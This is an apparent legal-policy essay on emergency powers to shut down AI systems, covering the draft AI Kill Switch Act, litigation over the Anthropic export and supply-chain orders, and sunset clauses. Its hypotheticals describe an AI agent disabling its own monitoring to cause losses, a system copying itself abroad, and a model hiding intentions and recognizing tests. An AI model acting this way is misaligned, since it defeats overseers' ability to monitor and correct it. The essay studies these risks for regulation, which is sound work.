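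The government probably based the Anthropic order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Commerce often uses private letters under that law to restrict computer chip shipments to particular Chinese buyers. But Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether export law can control who uses a model. The 2018 act also exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, which would have left Anthropic with fewer arguments than the Kill Switch Act would give it.

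Lieu's office complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law", but it isn't clear that his bill would have worked better. The bill requires that an incident has already occurred, while a jailbreak shows what somebody could make a system do. Officials could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. If a court rejected that argument, they couldn't use the bill until the model did something worse.

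### Whether Congress authorized the order

The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) shows the risk of basing an emergency order on a statute that fits it poorly. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law. The law let him "regulate" imports, but the Court held, by six votes to three, that this did not include the power to tax them. The ruling did not depend on whether the emergencies were real, so better evidence of danger would not have changed the outcome.

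Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the idea that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic importance. The Court had relied on the same idea in the eviction case. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. An order to halt a leading AI model could face either argument if it rested on a general law about trade or emergencies.

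TikTok's history is another example. In 2020, federal trial judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the app under the 1977 law, partly because that law protects the exchange of informational materials. Congress passed a statute aimed at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

Small differences in wording also mattered in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes.

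One statute, section 3252, concerns the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or "otherwise subvert[ing]" a system. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, partly because the company did not fit the definition of an "adversary" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The other statute, section 4713, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government under that law on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

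The majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Based on the words around it, she took "manipulate" to mean hostile or deceptive acts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

Neither designation was a full halt order, since Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public. The Pentagon was also acting as a customer, and even the California judge agreed that it could choose its own AI supplier. A judge might therefore require a stronger justification from an official who shut a system down for everyone. Still, the two rulings are the best available evidence of how courts treat an urgent national-security action against one AI company.

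### The evidence behind an urgent decision

The California judge called the government's record "slim". It consisted mainly of a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Officials had claimed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models inside national security systems, but they later backed away from that claim. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining claim was that they could not trust the company.

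The government's conduct weakened that claim. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which would have implied that the models were essential to national security. Afterward, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told the company the two sides were "very close". The judge accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she did not think its officials had acted as if they feared sabotage.

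The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern because Claude had refused some tasks from government users and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed using Claude in an overseas military operation. Section 4713 requires an official to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The judges let Hegseth make what they called a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would have caused delay and expense.

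This resembles the tolerance for blunt rules that Justice Alito thought officials deserved early in an emergency. That tolerance is easier to defend when a customer changes suppliers than when an official shuts down a public service. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, but a hospital that had built its records system around a halted model might not be able to replace the model in a week.

Seventeen former national security officials urged the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the September decision. Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he made the formal determination, and the officials called this sequence "the hallmark of pretext", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk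 Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court may therefore overturn the September decision.

A court reviewing a halt order would also ask whether the order would work. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could quickly use such a law against cyber intrusions. If a system has already copied itself to servers abroad, turning it off at the company's data center may achieve little. Judge Dennis similarly doubted that Texas's pause on abortions would work.

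### One company and secret evidence

Pandemic restrictions applied to whole cities and states. In a 1915 tax case, *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, Justice Holmes explained that officials need not hear everyone before making such a broad rule, because too many people are affected and they can protect themselves through politics. But an order against a named company is closer to the SARS and Ebola quarantines, which officials had to justify person by person.

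A company could therefore claim that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled it to notice and a chance to respond. The dispute would be over whether these must come before the order or could come after it. In California, the judge held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation because the government had not shown any urgency. The D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing afterward because it thought the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. That position is harder to accept because the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, though replacing software inside military systems does take time.

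A real AI emergency, such as a system attacking a power grid, might leave the secretary no time to hold a hearing or invite written comments. But the Kill Switch Act does not require officials to show the company their evidence even afterward. A company that received a letter like the one about Fable 5 would have 48 hours to answer the government's case without having seen the evidence.

A single company could also find it harder to win early relief. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military decisions during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The harm would look less contained if millions of customers lost a service. Anthropic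 said hundreds of millions of people had access to the models it disabled in June.

Secret evidence is another difference from the pandemic. Governors relied largely on public data about infections, which churches and their experts could dispute. Evidence about an AI system may be classified or belong to the company. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court said it had relied only on the public record, and Justice Gorsuch welcomed the Court's refusal to consider classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Court could decide without that material because the public evidence was enough. If the only proof that a model is dangerous comes from an intelligence source, a court would have to read it privately or decide without it.

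### Free speech and TikTok v. Garland

*TikTok* is the government's best precedent on free speech. Congress had barred American companies from distributing or supporting the app, which about 170 million Americans used, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because Congress's concern about China collecting users' data had nothing to do with what people said on the app. The Court unanimously upheld the law and gave considerable weight to the government's prediction of what China might do with the data.

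A court could treat a halt order the same way if officials acted because a system was breaking into computers. The order would be harder to defend if officials objected to what the system told people, such as its answers about politics, because restrictions on the content of speech usually trigger strict scrutiny. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects a model's output, but users could also claim a right to receive information.

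*TikTok* doesn't justify the same deference to an order that an official writes overnight. Congress passed the TikTok law after years of investigation, and the owner had 270 days to sell. The law also concerned a foreign adversary, while the leading AI companies in the United States are mostly American. The justices decided the case in a week because the ban was about to begin, but Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it, which might lead judges to examine the next claim of urgency more closely.

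Anthropic raised a different free speech claim, that the government had punished it for its public criticism. The California judge agreed, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed because the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. A halt order against a company that had recently quarreled with the administration would invite the same claim, even if the danger were real.

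### Why the Tandon comparison does not transfer

*Tandon*'s rule protects religious exercise, so an AI company can't trigger strict scrutiny just by showing that a rival got better treatment. TikTok made a similar comparison, arguing that other companies also collected Americans' data. The Court answered that the government did not have to solve the whole problem at once. A church that used a halted model to translate sermons might be able to invoke *Tandon* if banks could keep using the model, but that case would be unusual.

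A company can also bring an equal protection claim if officials single it out, but it normally has to show that they had no rational basis for doing so. The Kill Switch Act's thresholds would easily pass that test. They exclude systems that cost less than $100 million in computing power to develop, and purely academic and non-commercial ones. Congress may reasonably start with the largest companies, even though some of the excluded systems could be dangerous.

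The government takes a greater risk when officials grant favors in a particular order. An agency that treats similar cases differently has to explain why, and a weak explanation can make its decision arbitrary. Anthropic complained in June that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. If Commerce had defended the order in court, it would have needed to show that Fable 5 was more dangerous or that the department planned to act against the other models too.

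An exemption for the government could especially weaken a halt order in court. If officials halted a model for the public but kept using it to find flaws in their own networks, they would have to explain which precautions made their own use safe and why a bank's security team could not take the same ones. Under *Tandon*, states must answer much the same question about worship, but a judge reviewing a halt order would accept a reasonable answer without requiring proof that no milder measure would work.

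### A hypothetical halt from day 2 to year 2

Suppose Congress passes the Kill Switch Act as drafted. An AI agent working for a payments company disables its own monitoring and causes $150 million in losses before anyone notices. The secretary orders the developer to shut the system down for all its customers.

| Time | What the government could show | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Logs of the incident and an early estimate of the losses | Did a covered incident occur, and was a full shutdown plausibly proportionate? |
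| Day 60 | An audit, the developer's incident report and first tests of the preserved model | Has the developer seen the evidence, and could some customers safely return? |
| Month 6 | Repeated tests, including tests of any repair | Was the original order reasonable on the evidence available when the secretary issued it? |
| Year 2 | Proof that the defect remains, or only a record of the old incident | Does the developer still have a way to challenge the order? |

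On day 2, the developer could ask the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order, but it would almost certainly lose, because the judges would be weighing its lost sales against a danger nobody yet understood. Henderson was one of the three judges who refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation in April 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). She later concluded that the designation was unlawful. A developer could likewise lose in the first weeks even with a good case.

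By day 60, the secretary would have had the preserved model for weeks and could have tested whether it disabled its monitoring again, so ignorance would be a poor excuse. Justice Alito thought Nevada should have corrected its crude cap on attendance at worship services within 57 days. If the tests showed that the agent misbehaved only when it could edit its own software, the secretary would need a reason not to restore it for customers who never gave it that access. Day 60 would also be the developer's last day to petition the court.

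The court would probably still be considering the petition in month 6. The D.C. Circuit expedited the case over the Pentagon's designation and still ruled 206 days after Hegseth made it. Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally look at the evidence the agency had at the time. If the developer repaired the system in month 4, the court could still uphold the order because the repair did not exist on day 1. In the churches' cases, by contrast, judges could consider how conditions had changed, because the churches were asking for injunctions.

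A developer with a repaired system would have to ask the secretary to lift the order, then sue if the secretary refused or never answered. The draft provides no procedure for such a request after the first 48 hours. General administrative law might allow the suit, but courts usually defer heavily to agencies accused of failing to act.

This becomes the main problem in the second year, when the argument that deference should expire is strongest but the 60-day deadline has long passed. The developer could restart the system and contest the penalties, but few companies would risk owing $600 million for the first 30 days.

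If a court did hear the case, the result should depend on what made the system dangerous. Rivals would probably have released more capable models by then, so if the secretary had feared the system's general ability to attack computers, keeping it switched off would achieve little. If the problem was a hidden tendency to disable monitoring, the rivals' progress would be irrelevant, and the secretary could defend the order by showing that the system still had that tendency.

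The danger might also have grown, for example if similar agents had caused three more incidents, each worse than the last. That would strengthen the case for keeping the system off, and probably for acting against those agents too. But the incidents would be new evidence, and a court could reasonably expect the secretary to make a new decision based on them instead of relying on the order from day 1.

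## Writing expiry and renewal into emergency powers

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down an AI system indefinitely, since the July 2026 draft sets no end date for an order. Congress could add a sunset clause. State legislatures added many such clauses to governors' powers after 2020, and federal law has older examples. Some have restrained officials and others have done almost nothing, depending mostly on who has to act to keep the power in force.

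### The order, the declaration and the enabling law

The enabling law is the statute that creates an emergency power. A declaration is an official's finding that an emergency exists, which activates the power to give orders. An order forbids something, such as opening a church or running an AI model. Each can have its own end date, and for each the drafter must decide who may renew it, what they must find first, and what happens if nobody acts.

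The official who issued an order is usually best placed to renew it, because they have the staff and the evidence. Before renewing it, the official should have to find that the particular measure, such as a shutdown, is still necessary and that nothing milder would work. If the order lapses, the people under it can go back to what they were doing, but the official can still issue a different order.

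A legislature is better suited to renewing a declaration. Whether a crisis still justifies special powers is partly a political judgment, and legislators can make it without studying every order. But a mistake has larger consequences, because the orders that depend on a declaration normally lapse with it.

Only the legislature can renew an enabling law. This is awkward for a standby power, which is enacted before a crisis for an official to use once a stated trigger is met. The Kill Switch Act would create such a power. If the Act had a five-year sunset and no incident occurred in that time, the power could lapse a month before somebody needed it.

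The draft also does not separate the declaration from the order. The secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred" and can then order a shutdown. That finding will still be true in ten years, so it is useless as a test for renewal. Congress would have to require a further finding that the danger continues. Another House bill from July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), could help with the wording, since it defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is "present or impending".

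Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to review the rules for developers' safety frameworks every year. At least every two years, the official would have to review the thresholds that determine which companies the bill covers, and publish the reasons for keeping or raising them. These reviews are weaker than sunsets because the rules and thresholds would stay in force if the official skipped a review.

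### What state legislatures did after 2020

State legislators introduced more than 750 bills to limit governors' emergency powers in 2020 and 2021. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, counts fifteen states whose legislatures succeeded. He adds Michigan, where the state supreme court limited the governor's powers, and puts the sixteen states' share of the U.S. population at about 43 percent. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that 21 states had passed new laws by May 2022 that limited state executive authority over public health emergency orders.

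Kentucky Governor Andy Beshear declared an emergency on March 6, 2020. The state supreme court upheld his orders that November but pointed out that legislators could narrow the powers they had given him. They did so in February 2021, over his vetoes. Under the new laws, his emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless the legislature extended them, and he would need the attorney general's approval to suspend a statute.

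Beshear sued, and a trial judge blocked the new laws in March. The legislature then passed a resolution, over another veto, that extended many of his orders by 30 to 90 days and ended the rest. It also set his original declaration to end on June 28. The judge blocked the resolution too, so the new limits had little effect until late summer.

In *Cameron v. Beshear* (2021), the Kentucky Supreme Court told the trial judge on August 21 to lift the injunction. JURIST's *Kentucky Supreme Court backs laws limiting governor's emergency powers* (2021) reports the court's view that the governor had no emergency powers beyond those the legislature gave him. Louisville Public Media (2021) noted that the justices did not decide whether the laws were constitutional. Still, their reasoning suggests that legislators who create an emergency power can also put a time limit on it.

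Pennsylvania Governor Tom Wolf's emergency declaration lasted 90 days, and he could renew it himself. He did so on June 3, 2020, the day before it was due to expire, according to the Pennsylvania Office of the Governor's *Amendment to Proclamation of Disaster Emergency* (2021). Legislators tried to end the emergency with a resolution that they refused to send him for signature or veto. The state supreme court ruled that they could not bypass him, so they had to amend the state constitution.

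In May 2021, voters passed a constitutional amendment, which did not need Wolf's approval, by about 52 percent to 48. It cut the time limit on emergency declarations from 90 days to 21 (Spotlight PA, 2021) and let lawmakers extend them "in whole or part" (Counsel Stack, *Pennsylvania Constitution*). It also stops a governor from issuing a new declaration on "the same or substantially similar facts and circumstances" without lawmakers' approval, which closes the loophole that the governors of Michigan and Wisconsin had used. Legislators ended Wolf's COVID-19 declaration in June 2021.

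Schwab lists other periods, from 10 days in Wyoming, for orders restricting movement, to 90 days in Ohio. Tennessee and Virginia chose 45 days. Florida limited local governments' emergency orders, which now expire after seven days unless the local governing body votes to extend them, and can't last more than 42 days in total, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority* (2021).

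Arkansas reversed the usual default, under which an emergency ends unless legislators renew it. A public health emergency in Arkansas lasts 60 days, and the governor submits any extension to a council of legislators. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) describes a similar rule for emergency orders, which continue unless the council votes to deny renewal. The orders therefore stay in force if the council deadlocks, whereas in Pennsylvania a deadlock in the legislature ends the emergency.

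### The Uniform Law Commission's model act

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, tried to find a compromise in its Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act of 2023. *Resecuring Public Health Powers*, a set of slides by the law professor Robert Gatter, describes a draft of the act. A governor's declaration would last 90 days, and the orders under it would expire with it unless renewed. The governor could renew both any number of times.

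Each renewal would have to meet the same standards as the original decision. The governor would need a rational basis in the evidence available by then and have to publish a record supporting each order. The legislature would have to be able to sit during at least the first five days of a renewed declaration, but it would not have to approve anything. Courts could set aside a decision that was arbitrary or rested on factual findings that lacked substantial evidence.

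Diller (2024), in *Governors Slightly More Bound*, objects that the act would still let governors rule indefinitely, and that a competent governor could easily get around its procedural requirements. Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks instead that it would restrict governors too much and invite too many lawsuits. He points to a rule in the final version that bars a governor from declaring a substantially similar emergency for at least 15 days after one expires. If a governor let a declaration lapse and the disease came back a week later, the governor would have to wait at least eight more days to declare a new emergency.

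Schwab found that no state had introduced the act. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) has a stricter rival model. Under it, orders that seriously restrict constitutional rights generally expire after seven days unless legislators have time to vote on them. According to Gatter's slides, ALEC would also require such orders to pass strict scrutiny.

The draft's written record would be useful for a halt order, even if the draft's unlimited renewals are too generous. A 15-day ban on reissuing an order would be a bad idea for AI, because a system that could break into other computers might do a lot of damage in that time.

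### Whether sunsets restrain anyone

The National Emergencies Act contains the best-known American sunset clause, and one of the weakest. Congress passed the Act in 1976, when four emergencies were still in force, the earliest from 1933. A national emergency now ends after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice continuing it, which he can do without anyone else's agreement. Presidents have kept dozens of emergencies going this way. They kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979 over the hostage crisis in Iran even after the hostages came home in January 1981.

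The act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. For decades they mostly ignored this requirement, and the emergencies continued. Congress had originally planned to end emergencies without the president's signature, but in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In 2019 it voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

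An old emergency declaration may still be needed. Most support economic sanctions that many legislators want to keep. But yearly renewal does little to separate the useful declarations from the rest, because a president can continue an emergency with a few standard paragraphs.

The United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave more power to legislators. The House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the act's temporary provisions, and a no vote would have required ministers to end them within 21 days. Members of Parliament voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, then renewed them again that October. Most expired in March 2022, at the act's two-year limit.

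Members could only accept or reject the provisions as a package, which included help with sick pay as well as powers to detain people who might be infectious. Few would have wanted to end the sick pay to get rid of the detention powers. Kentucky's legislators had a much more useful choice because they could keep some of Beshear's orders without keeping them all.

The Coronavirus Act's time limits also did not cover the most important restrictions. Ministers imposed England's lockdowns under a 1984 public health act that had no expiry date. The regulations for the first lockdown had their own end date, and ministers had to review them at least every 21 days, but these were the same ministers who had made the regulations.

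The same could happen with AI. A sunset in the Kill Switch Act wouldn't limit an order based on export law, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic probably was, unless Congress applied the sunset to other statutes.

| Power | Period | Who can keep it going | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania declaration, since 2021 | 21 days | Legislature | It ends |
| Kentucky emergency orders, since 2021 | 30 days | Legislature | They end |
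| Arkansas public health emergency | 60 days | Governor, unless a legislative council objects | A requested extension takes effect |
| Model act declaration (draft) | 90 days | Governor | It ends |
| U.S. national emergency | 1 year | President | It ends |
| UK Coronavirus Act, temporary provisions | 2 years, with votes every 6 months | House of Commons, at each vote | They continue until the two-year limit |

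The length of the period seems to matter less than who can renew it. Presidents can keep renewing a one-year emergency for decades, and a governor under the model act could do the same 90 days at a time. Pennsylvania's amendment constrained Wolf because legislators who disagreed with him controlled the renewal. That control is also a weakness, since they could refuse an extension for reasons unrelated to the disease.

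### Whether an end date helps the government in court

A sunset that does little to restrain officials could still help them win lawsuits. The Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's mortgage moratorium in *Blaisdell* partly because it was temporary. An end date also helped Texas defend its abortion restrictions in April 2020 and Hesse defend its Easter ban on church services. In June 2021, an end date kept the federal eviction ban in place for another month.

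An end date can also help protect the statute behind an order from being struck down. Schwab notes that when Michigan's supreme court struck down the state's 1945 emergency law, it objected to "remarkably broad" power that a governor could hold indefinitely without adequate standards. A time limit would have answered part of that objection, but might not have saved the law. Courts in Kentucky and Pennsylvania rejected similar challenges to their governors' powers in 2020, before either state adopted its new limits.

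The benefit of an expiry date shrinks with each renewal. Justice Gorsuch eventually counted California's "temporary" ban on indoor worship against the state. In Wisconsin, an open-ended reopening plan undermined the end date of an emergency order. An expiry date also can't give an agency authority that the statute doesn't grant, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found when it tried to bring back the eviction ban.

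A renewal date on a halt order would most clearly benefit the developer. Under the draft Kill Switch Act, a court could disregard a repair the developer made after the original order. If the secretary had to renew the order, each renewal would be a new decision based on current evidence, and the developer could challenge it.

The government would have to defend itself more often, but it would also have more recent tests to show the court. A judge who knows that the secretary must reconsider an order in 30 days may be more willing to leave it in place when the case for it is uncertain. Leaving it in place would be fair to the developer only if the secretary actually reconsidered it.

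### Waiting, deadlock and routine renewal

An AI developer, unlike a virus, could wait out an emergency order, leaving the fault unrepaired and switching the system back on when the order lapsed. The smallest companies the Kill Switch Act covers earn $500 million a year from AI, or about $1.4 million a day, so a 30-day shutdown would cost them around $41 million. That is a strong incentive to fix the problem, but some companies could afford to wait.

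The system might also behave well until the order expired, if it knew about the order and could hide its intentions. The secretary should therefore have to decide again by the expiry date, with no guarantee of release. Renewal would be easy to justify if the developer had repaired nothing. Congress could also pause the countdown while a developer withheld the model or its logs, so that nobody could gain by stalling.

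Deadlock is a more serious problem. Schwab imagines a Montana wildfire that is only 40 percent contained when the governor's 21 days run out and too few of the state's part-time legislators can gather to vote. Congress meets for much more of the year, but it often fails to pass bills that most of its members support, so it could let a dangerous AI system restart without ever deciding that it was safe.

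Schwab proposes that a long emergency automatically trigger a legislative session, and he considers limits of 60 to 90 days reasonable if extensions are easy to pass. To ensure a vote, Congress could write a rule that keeps committees and filibusters from blocking an extension. But each house can change its own rules, and Congress can easily neglect such a duty, as it has with the six-month meetings required by the National Emergencies Act.

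Arkansas's solution, in which an emergency is renewed if legislators do nothing, would not work well at the federal level. Congress could block an extension only by passing a law, which the president could veto, so the arrangement would end up much like the National Emergencies Act.

Falling back to lighter limits would do more to reduce the harm from deadlock. The Kill Switch Act, a draft bill for the U.S. House of Representatives, already lists graduated measures that the secretary would have to consider when writing rules for companies. They include slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving its users to an earlier version. If one of these took effect when a shutdown lapsed, a failed vote would neither keep the system off nor put it straight back into full use.

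To keep renewal from becoming routine, Congress could require new written findings each time, much as Arizona requires its governor to give legislators a written report and a briefing before renewing a public health emergency. Findings can become routine too, so the burden of proof should rise with each renewal. The secretary may have only reasonable suspicion on the second day of a halt, but should be able to show much more after three months with a preserved copy of the model.

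A rising burden is risky because evidence about AI systems may not improve as fast as evidence about a virus did. The better a system is at hiding a fault during tests, the harder it is to justify keeping it off. Limits that apply during real use would reduce this risk, since they don't depend on the system behaving the same way in a laboratory.

### An illustrative set of terms for the Kill Switch Act

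The following terms are only an illustration. No legislator has proposed them, and the periods are guesses at a workable balance.

| What expires | Period | Who may renew it | Required finding | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order | 30 days, then 60 days per renewal | The secretary | The system is still dangerous and lighter limits would not be enough | Lighter limits apply for 60 days, then end |
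| Emergency determination | 180 days | Congress, by passing a law | The danger continues | All shutdowns under it end, and lighter limits apply for 60 days |
| The power itself | 5 years | Congress, by passing a law | None | No new orders, but existing ones run to their end dates |

Six rules would go with these periods:

1. The secretary must base each renewal on tests or other evidence gathered since the last decision, and must give the developer written findings within seven days, including a summary of any classified evidence.
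2. The original order needs substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the secretary's conclusion. At the first renewal, the secretary must show that the danger more likely than not remains. Later renewals need clear and convincing evidence, which means the danger must be highly probable.
3. The developer can challenge the order and each renewal in the D.C. Circuit, which must give the case priority and try to rule within 30 days.
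4. If a shutdown is still in force on day 150, both houses of Congress must vote by day 170 on extending the determination.
5. The secretary cannot reissue a lapsed shutdown on substantially similar facts, but can issue a new one after a new incident or in response to important new evidence.
6. The clock on an order stops while the developer withholds evidence it has to provide.

Under rule 4, Congress should vote on extending the emergency, not one developer's shutdown. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named person or company by statute, and a law extending that shutdown would invite a challenge on that ground.

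### One renewal and one lapse

Take the earlier example of an AI agent at a payments company that disabled its own monitoring and caused $150 million in losses. The secretary shuts it down for every customer on day 0. By day 30, government testers have run the preserved model 80 times. It disabled its monitoring in 9 of the 40 trials in which it could edit its own software, and in none of the 40 in which it could not. (These numbers are invented.)

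The secretary renews the shutdown for 60 days, but only for customers who give the agent that access. Other customers get the agent back under lighter limits. The developer challenges the renewal and loses, because a failure rate of more than one in five makes it more likely than not that the danger remains. Even so, most of its customers have the agent back, and it knows from the findings what it has to repair.

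The developer finishes a repair on day 60. Testers run the new version 200 times with full access and see no failures. The secretary suspects that the agent has learned to recognize tests but can't prove it. A second renewal would need clear and convincing evidence, so the secretary lets the shutdown lapse on day 90.

Two hundred clean trials, if representative, would rule out a failure rate above about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. But at that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 payments a day could still fail 150 times daily, so the trials don't prove that it is safe. From day 90 to day 150, it therefore has to run under monitoring that it can't edit, with a cap on the size of each payment.

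If nothing goes wrong, those limits end on day 150 and Congress never has to vote. If the agent tries to disable its monitoring on day 120, the secretary can treat that as a new incident and order another shutdown, starting again with the lowest burden of proof.

A secretary could abuse that fresh start. Under the draft, a covered incident need not cause any harm, so an official who wanted to keep a company offline could probably find a new one every few months, much as Wisconsin's governor found new reasons to declare an emergency. Congress could prevent this by requiring at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage before a second shutdown. But then a secretary who caught the agent repeating the same behavior on day 120 would have to leave it running if it had not yet caused that much harm.
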